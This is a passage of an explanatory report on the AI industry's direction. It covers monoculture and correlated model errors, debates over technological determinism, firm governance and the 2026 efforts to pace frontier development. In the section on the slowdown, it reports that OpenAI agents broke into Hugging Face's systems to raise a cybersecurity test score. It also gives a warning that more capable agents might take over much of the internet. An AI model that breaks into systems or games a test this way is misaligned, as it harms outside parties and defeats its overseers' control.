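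Surveys of actual use give these economists some support. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that when business customers built Claude into their own software, 77% of the sampled use was automation, meaning the model did a task with little human involvement. In the Claude app, automation and collaboration were about equally common. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that people sought information or advice in about half of all messages and asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft or a computer program, in 40%. In messages about work, they asked it to produce something 56% of the time.

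Individuals used AI largely as an assistant, while businesses that built it into their software mostly used it to automate tasks. Automation is expected in that setting, because businesses build models into software so that nobody has to type each request. Automating a task also doesn't necessarily replace a worker. Both surveys predate the personal agents of 2026, which handle whole errands.

The surveys show that one general model can both assist workers and automate their tasks, which leaves much of the choice between the two to customers. Developers influence that choice when they train models to work for hours without supervision, and when they present all paid work as their market, as Anthropic reportedly did to investors. The surveys can't show whether developers could have earned as much from tools designed to assist workers.

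### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended and is more accurate than the people it replaces. Concern about monoculture usually focuses on a different risk, that a hidden flaw will harm everyone at once.

A simplified, invented example shows why. Two companies each want to hire one person, and one applicant is outstanding. Each company's own recruiters recognise this applicant 80% of the time, independently of the other company's recruiters. An algorithm available to both companies recognises the applicant 90% of the time, but when it fails, it fails for both. A coin toss decides which company hires first. The table gives a company's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

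| The company uses | Competitor uses recruiters | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 48% | 44% |
| The algorithm | 54% | 45% |

A company does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does. Yet when both use it, each has a 45% chance of hiring the applicant, compared with 48% if both had kept their recruiters. The applicant's chance of being hired by either company falls from 96% to 90%, because the second company no longer independently assesses someone the first has overlooked.

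Kleinberg and Raghavan's model is more general. Applicants vary in quality, and each company hires the best remaining person on its own imperfect ranking. Their theorem for two companies has two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, either ranking's top choice must still be better, on average, than its second. Second, a company must benefit when the competitor that hires before it is less accurate. Under these conditions, there is some level of accuracy at which both companies rationally choose the better algorithm and together hire worse people than if neither had used it.

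The losses in their examples are small. With three companies and four applicants, each company's hire has an average quality of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another case the loss is about 4%. Sharing an algorithm makes no difference under one standard model of how people rank things, and under another it can be better than an equally accurate independent opinion. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the greatest possible loss in a similar hiring market, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

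### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An employer could avoid the shared algorithm by buying from another developer, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. In the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

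Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The best models from two leading developers may therefore provide less of a second opinion than two weaker models would.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each of 20 employers interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every employer would have picked the same people.

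Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. When the simulation also limited each employer to one hire, the newest models gave employers the best results despite tending to make the same mistakes. Applicants who found a job also got one they liked better when employers agreed about whom they wanted, because the most popular applicants had more offers to choose from.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question what such agreement proves, since models may fail the same question simply because it is hard. When the researchers accounted for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each wrong answer, the unexplained agreement between models shrank greatly and sometimes became slightly negative. But they also found that this adjustment can hide a real monoculture, because if all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the questions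 it affects are counted as hard.

The reason two models agree matters little to a hospital that wants the second to catch the first one's errors. If both miss the same diagnosis, the result for the patient is the same whether the case was difficult or the models learned from the same data. The raw figure of 60% is therefore more useful here, although it comes from exam questions rather than patients.

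### Similar answers to open questions

Many requests to AI have no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4, 58% of which involved creative writing. They chose 100 and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They then used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and score the similarity between pairs of answers, with 1 meaning identical.

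Among the 25 models that Jiang and colleagues report in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a range of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues worry that people who repeatedly read such similar text will come to think more alike.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, consider these scores hard to interpret. A score of 0.8 looks very high next to the 0.11 or so for answers to unrelated questions, partly because answers to the same question share a subject and format. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas about the same question, typical scores were around 0.7, and 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often,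 so shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity.

They also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80% of the answers compared it to a river. Neither group gave the same questions to people, many of whom might also have chosen a river. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the wording of a request reliably made answers more varied. An application firm can reword requests itself, so its product need not sound like others built on the same model.

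### Single points of failure

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that shared reliance on a few models creates single points of failure and noted that there was little research on how to predict or prevent them.

Outages are the simplest case. On September 3, 2026, a fault at Anthropic caused errors for Cursor users on five Claude models, according to Prismix's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026). Having five models to choose from did not protect users, because Anthropic ran them all. Cursor's users could still switch to another developer's model, but a hospital whose software works with only one supplier's models could not.

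A mistaken judgement could do more damage than an outage. People notice an outage immediately, but many organisations might act on a mistaken judgement before anyone noticed it. If several banks used the same model to detect fraud, a criminal who found a way past one bank's checks might get past them all.

Running extra copies of a model adds little protection. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had copies of a language model answer forecasting questions and measured how closely their errors matched. The correlation was 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent forecasters:

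effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

For ten copies, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. A market of ten copies was right 68% of the time and a single copy 70%, a difference within the margin of error.

Central control can also make repairs faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the company hosting a closed model can fix a known flaw for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone install an update, so old flaws may remain in other firms' products for years.

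### Application firms, open models and second suppliers

Firms that build applications on other companies' models have more power than that dependence suggests. Cursor reached a value of $60 billion largely by selling access to such models. It could do this because it had customers and knew how programmers work. OpenEvidence owes its success with physicians to its medical sources and design. Developers of general models can copy these products, but they can't know every profession as well as a firm that serves only one.

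Firms that fear a cutoff can switch to an open-weight model, but they have to pay someone to run it and accept that it will be some months behind the best. A maker of contract software can probably manage this more easily than a company like Cursor, whose customers want the strongest programming model available.

Other firms use several models at once. *Beyond Monoliths* proposes software "judges" that assess how well each model handles different kinds of question, and a router that sends each request to the most suitable one. Simple arithmetic could go to a cheap model and a legal question to a specialist. Small developers could then reach customers who now send everything to one large model. However, whoever controlled a popular router could also become a gatekeeper. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, which sells routing software.

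*Beyond Monoliths* also appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but only 80% if they always make the same errors. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that language models fall between these two cases. A second supplier therefore protects a business well against a price rise, a cutoff or an outage, but only partly against model errors, because both suppliers' models may make the same ones.

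## Do market forces or deliberate choices explain the trend?

The convictions of a few founders and funders probably explain why companies began to pursue AGI so early, but commercial incentives better explain why firms that never shared those convictions now build very similar systems.

If market forces explain the trend, firms with other beliefs would have built similar general-purpose systems at about the same time, and competitors would have replaced any firm that did not. If deliberate choices explain it, different founders, funders or governments would have produced something else, such as many specialised systems or tools that assist workers. Neither claim can be tested directly, so the evidence has to come from other technologies, from the years before AI made money, and from firms that started with different aims.

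### The argument that AI's path is fixed

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a path that people can do little to change. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the entire economy. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

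Barnett and colleagues' first evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephone designs on the same day. The world would still have had telephones without Bell. Barnett and colleagues think language models appeared in the same way. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

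They also argue that societies with no contact converge on the same solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems that replace workers to outcompete those that assist them, and they expect countries that refuse to use the first kind to fall far behind. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean faster, but somebody still has to be in the room. A robot that needs no help removes that limit, because a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

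Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but doubt that anyone can prevent it. They address two obvious counterexamples. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do the same job at a similar cost. Human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation, and it would take decades to give any country an advantage. Nuclear weapons, however, have no real substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. The US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

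These examples support a weaker conclusion. The case of Bell and Gray shows that somebody would have invented the telephone, but not which companies would have owned the network or what they would have charged. Hall and Héroult didn't know of each other's work, whereas AI developers study one another closely, so the 16 developers that had overtaken the original GPT-4 by late 2024 may have been copying a proven success. Even the Aztec example is mixed. Peoples in ancient Mexico made wheeled toys but didn't use wheels for transport, probably because they had no animals to pull carts.

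Barnett and colleagues also have a commercial interest in their conclusion, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that societies can advance some technologies ahead of others without giving up on progress. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the argument assumes humanity will always coordinate poorly. A civilisation that learned to act more deliberately could choose among possible technologies, and Kulveit thinks the long-term trend is toward more deliberate action.

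### The argument that companies chose it

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that technology "does not have a preordained direction". Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, summarises their main historical example, the electrification of factories. Engineers and managers reorganised production around electric machines and created new jobs such as welding. After the Second World War, when unions were strong, many workers shared in the gains. From the 1970s, unions lost power and fewer new kinds of job appeared.

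Businesses often say that their competitors force them to automate. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that companies in countries with stronger labour institutions make different choices and still compete successfully abroad.

Acemoglu applies the argument to AI in Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025). He thinks the industry has made four linked choices: to pursue AGI instead of tools for people, to automate existing tasks instead of creating new ones, to build general models instead of specialised ones, and to treat progress as a contest between countries. As an alternative, he points to J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist who hoped in 1960 that people and computers would think in close partnership. Acemoglu credits this tradition with the computer mouse, hyperlinks and the internet.

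He gives two reasons why the industry went the other way. The economic reason is that large technology companies know how to make money from automation and advertising, but it is much less clear how to profit from tools that complement workers. The ideological reason, which he suspects matters more, is a belief that machines should surpass people, or that machines controlled by a few people should rule everyone else.

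Acemoglu's economic reason is close to the market explanation. If nobody knows how to profit from the alternative, a founder with better values would have had trouble paying for it. Licklider's ideas didn't need to be profitable, because from 1962 he ran a Pentagon research office that funded much of the early work on interactive computing. Acemoglu makes a stronger case for choice when he discusses the rules under which firms seek profit. Governments could end the tax advantage of machines over workers and make companies pay for the data they collect, which might make different products profitable.

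Gans agrees that the direction of technology is a choice, as he argued in a 2019 book with Andrew Leigh. He disputes Acemoglu and Johnson's assumptions that AI will raise productivity only a little and that employers will undervalue their workers' long-term contribution. Reorganising a business around AI is hard, so he expects companies to do it only where the gain is large. He points to programmers whose productivity rose by up to 50% with GitHub's Copilot.

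He also uses one of their own examples against them. AI experts once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but employers evidently didn't rush to replace them. Demand for radiologists has risen since 2016, because a full diagnosis takes more than reading an image.

None of this shows that AI's path was inevitable. But if companies adopt only what makes them much more productive, their decisions follow profit closely, and an executive's ideology has less influence.

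### Technologies that people held back

The determinist argument depends on restraint being rare when a technology is valuable. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that such restraint is common and lists technologies that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons. The table takes five cases from that list and adds encryption, which Barnett and colleagues use to argue the opposite.

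| Technology | What happened | How far it resembles AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Strict regulation held back new plants | Little, because other fuels can do the same job |
| Human cloning | Most countries avoided it, without a common agreement | Little, because any advantage would take decades to appear |
| Strep A vaccines | US regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide | Partly: the benefits were large, but few companies stood to earn much |
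| Early genetic engineering | Researchers paused some experiments and then agreed on rules at Asilomar in 1975 | Partly: the scientists saw a danger in their own work, but had little money at stake |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them, far fewer than could build them | Closely in rivalry between states, but the weapons have no customers |
| Strong encryption | US restrictions failed in the 1990s | Closely once a model's parameters are public; much less before, because training needs scarce chips |

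The list shows that restraint is possible. But none of these technologies was already earning a few companies tens of billions of dollars a year when people tried to restrain it, so the list gives little reason to expect restraint to be easy for AI. Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

Grace also doubts that demand drives invention as strongly as determinists assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. A determinist can reply that penicillin arrived anyway, but the 11-year delay is nearly as long as the time between DeepMind's founding and ChatGPT.

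Grace's other argument is that a machine likely to destroy its maker has no value to its maker, so no market force pushes anyone to build it. A simple game illustrates this. Building costs a player 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, but if anybody builds, there is a probability p that both lose 10 units. Building alone is then worth

−1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p

which is more than the zero a player gets if nobody builds only when p is below 45%. If the other player is going to build anyway, building is worth −1 − 10p and staying out is worth −10, so building pays whenever p is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player wants to do whatever the other does.

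Market forces and beliefs about AI's danger are hard to separate as explanations. Two companies with the same costs and customers would act differently if one put the danger at, say, 10% and the other at 60%. The market rewards building AI partly because most of the people who build it think the danger is low enough, or far enough away, to go ahead.

### Who paid before there was a market?

AGI had no customers when Demis Hassabis presented DeepMind to the public in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on machines that might improve themselves until they far surpass people. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted to meet Peter Thiel, who funded the event. Thiel later provided £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised. A year before the summit, Thiel had said his greatest fear was that the Singularity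 would take too long, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

Other investors were harder to persuade. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), an angel investor's blog post, quotes Hassabis saying that finding the initial money was "very hard", and notes that DeepMind had no product or revenue.

Investors often back companies without revenue, so the lack of a market doesn't prove that Thiel invested in DeepMind out of conviction. He also liked the bet because it was unfashionable, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong summary of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. When Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, the early investors made a 5,000% return. But if most investors turned the company down, DeepMind depended on a few unusual people, as we would expect if deliberate choices explain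 the trend.

By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. Neural networks had begun to win contests, and large companies were bidding for the people who understood them. Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind, but Hassabis refused because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

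Accounts differ on whether DeepMind had to sell. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games, while the review describes growing money problems. Hassabis mainly wanted compute, and Google could credibly promise enough. In 2017 DeepMind charged other companies in Google's group £54 million for its services and still lost £282 million. Google could easily afford the loss, but few independent companies could have. So by 2014 a large company would probably have paid for similar research even if DeepMind had never existed, though perhaps without AGI as the goal.

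OpenAI's founding in December 2015 is harder to explain by market forces, because it was a nonprofit and its donors could not expect a return. They announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from others. According to the review, Musk had tried to buy DeepMind and resented losing it to Google. He and Reid Hoffman then attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard the company's plans and backed OpenAI as a rival. Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would work together on one project, somewhat like the Manhattan Project.

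Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer is unconvinced, because much of Mallaby's own evidence concerns the motives of Musk and Altman. A personal quarrel and a fear of Google, rather than market forces, seem to have created a second AGI developer several years before customers would have paid for one.

Investors began to constrain OpenAI before customers did. By 2019 it needed Microsoft's money to pay for compute. It began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, but the sums were small. Merchant slightly overstates the point by writing that OpenAI had no business model at all before ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. The company reportedly took in about $28 million in 2022 and lost about $540 million. By the end of 2023 its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $1.6 billion. From then on, withdrawing or delaying a model could cost it a lot of revenue.

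### What firms with other beliefs built

Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and Google now develop large general models, though none of them was founded to build AGI. Google had the transformer and a working chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, so the technology would have existed without OpenAI.

DeepMind is a useful case because its leaders wanted AGI but disagreed with OpenAI about how to build it. They took inspiration from neuroscience, and according to the review, they looked down on OpenAI's approach as brute-force engineering. They underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while, but DeepMind now trains some of the world's largest general models.

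OpenAI changed direction too. It once trained systems to play the video game Dota 2 and control a robotic hand. By 2021 it had closed its robotics team, while its language models kept improving. Firms that started from different ideas ended up with similar products, as the market explanation predicts.

The similarity of today's AI products is good evidence that market forces sustain the trend toward general-purpose systems, but weaker evidence that they started it. Most of the large companies increased their spending on general-purpose models only after ChatGPT's success had shown that people wanted the product. Some company had to spend the money before it knew whether there was demand, and Google, worried about its reputation, might have waited for years.

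There is less evidence for the prediction that competitors will replace firms that refrain from building frontier models. Apple has no frontier model, but this has done it little obvious harm, and it remains one of the world's most valuable companies. However, its restraint did not reduce demand for general models, because Apple became a customer for one. In January 2026 it announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of its assistant, Siri.

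Governments have also made deliberate choices. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a shortage of money. Chinese companies have still built general-purpose models nearly as capable as the American ones. The restrictions, one of the strongest government interventions so far, changed who had compute and how carefully they had to use it, but did not change what kind of system they built.

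American support for the industry has also done little to favour one kind of AI over another. A 2022 law provided $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States, and chips can train both specialised and general models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These contracts favoured developers of general models, but they were small compared with what the companies were raising from investors.

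No government has spent nearly as much on specialised or assistive AI as the firms have spent on general models, so that approach has never had a fair test. AlphaFold suggests that public money can make a difference, since governments paid for much of the protein data behind it.

### Lock-in

A market can also settle on one technology when another would have served people just as well. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how this happens in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn from experience.

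Suppose a user prefers B by 10 units, and each earlier adopter adds 1 unit to a technology's value. Once A leads by more than 10 adopters, that user picks A. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general condition for choosing A:

A's lead > (b − a) / s

Here b and a are what B and A would be worth to the user if nobody else had adopted them, and s is the value each adopter adds. In the example, this is 10 / 1 = 10.

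Suppose the other half of the users prefer A just as strongly. A's lead then rises and falls at random until one technology is 11 adopters ahead, after which everyone chooses the leader. Each technology has a 50% chance of winning, and the contest lasts for 121 adopters on average. But if a rich supporter pays the first five users to take A, its chance rises to (5 + 11) / 22, or about 73%. Once A has won, a small subsidy for B achieves nothing, because A's advantage grows with every new user.

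Everyone in the model acts rationally in a free market, yet the result depends on who happened to arrive first. So even if markets explain the trend towards general AI, that doesn't mean the trend was inevitable.

In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur suggested that petrol cars had beaten steam cars partly because of a small, temporary lead in the late 1890s. He also cited the QWERTY keyboard, whose designer arranged the letters to stop early typewriters from jamming. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the keyboard example in 1990, arguing that the evidence for a better layout was poor. It is hard to prove that a losing technology would have been superior, because nobody developed it as fully.

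Arthur's model is a poor fit for competition between Claude and ChatGPT because its users choose once and keep what they chose, while AI customers can switch suppliers. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives railway gauges as an example of increasing returns, because a gauge is worth more to a railway when connecting lines also use it. Network effects of this kind are weak in AI.

Nobody in the model owns a technology either, so nobody can cut prices or advertise to get ahead, whereas AI companies do both. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electricity instead of gas because the electric power industry similarly swayed consumers decades ago.

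The choice between general and specialised AI fits Arthur's model of technology adoption somewhat better if the adopters are developers instead of customers. Each general model leaves behind software, experienced engineers and chips designed for the next one. A start-up that would prefer to build a medical system from scratch now finds it cheaper to adapt an open-weight general model. Still, developers choose again with every generation of models, and a data centre that trains chatbots can also train protein models. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption level off, but nobody knows whether that will happen with general models.

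Expectations may lock in general-purpose AI more firmly than equipment does. Arthur thought that when a technology's value depends on how many people will adopt it later, a belief about which technology will win could fulfil itself, even if it had little basis. Investors who expect general-purpose models to win fund their developers, and the alternatives then fail to improve. The investors' belief becomes a market force, so it makes little sense to ask whether the belief or the market is responsible.

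### How much freedom do the firms still have?

Anyone who wanted a leading AI company to change course would need both legal control and enough money to survive the change. OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Many of them expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

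Investors also pushed OpenAI to restructure. Its for-profit arm had capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. A later $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank could have shrunk by as much as half if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. But OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and after talks with them it agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

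DeepMind's founders tried to protect their independence by contract. One of Hodson's sources said that an agreement with Google gave an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Hassabis also tried for several years to separate DeepMind from Google, or at least to let it operate independently (Reuters, 2025), but Google kept it. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the unit, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that staff in London wondered whether Google was completing a transfer of power to its Californian headquarters. Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, so he may still have considerable influence.

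Anthropic's founders have much stronger protection. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects most of the board. Its trustees may not directly own the company's shares. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

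Public shareholders therefore can't dismiss Anthropic's leaders for putting safety before profit. But the company still has to pay its suppliers, and it has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing fast.

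Anthropic is nevertheless in a better position than OpenAI. Its operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, about 3% of revenue. OpenAI took in $10 billion in a quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). So OpenAI depends far more on investors' willingness to keep funding it, whatever rights its foundation has.

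Some of these plans are more flexible than they look. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A few months later, the company reportedly told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A developer can also rent out chips it doesn't need, as xAI has done with Anthropic.

The leading firms can still make expensive decisions. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business over its limits on weapons and surveillance, and OpenAI reportedly paused a large training run in August 2026. Founder control would also let Anthropic accept pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast capabilities improve, without its shareholders' consent. But a decision to build only specialised systems would be much harder, because Anthropic has promised its suppliers more money than it could plausibly earn from one or two industries. In 2015, when OpenAI had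 a few donors and no customers, its board could easily have made the same decision.

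## Can firms or governments change the pace and direction?

Governments can change the pace of AI development because a law can bind every developer in a country at once, but firms find it much harder. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies called for slower progress, but nearly everything they agreed to is voluntary, and the leading companies kept releasing stronger models. Redirecting development towards specialised systems or tools that assist people would probably take public money as well as rules.

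### The 2026 attempt to slow down

By the end of June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that Anthropic was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Some OpenAI researchers went further and signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier".

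The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

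On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His first reason was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

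Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so he thinks researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
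2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The others depend on competitors and governments.

Other leaders had also accepted that slower progress might be wise, but on different terms. Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that a somewhat slower pace would be good and would require coordination. Musk signed a 2023 open letter asking all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and announced his own AI company less than four months later. Felstead notes that no lab paused in response to the letter, since none could be confident the others would follow.

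OpenAI put more weight on common rules than on embedded evaluators. On September 21 it called for international technical standards led by the United States, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

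### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title refers to AI in general, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

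1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

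The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is not legally binding, but it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility".

An outside audit is weaker than what Amodei had proposed, because an auditor who visits occasionally sees less than one who works alongside the staff. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the independent assessments and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is fair, because a developer free to choose its auditor could pick a lenient one.

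The accord also does not limit speed. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president turned down the kind of cooperation Amodei's third step requires. Still, the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

### Proposals for actual limits

The November essay gives five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still thinks a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the law.

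Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about the states and liability, but objects to the plan's premise that careful management can make the risks very small. He believes that even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate. If so, getting other firms to copy those practices does not make up for racing alongside those firms.

On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

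Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gave the three tokens that actually came next in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is

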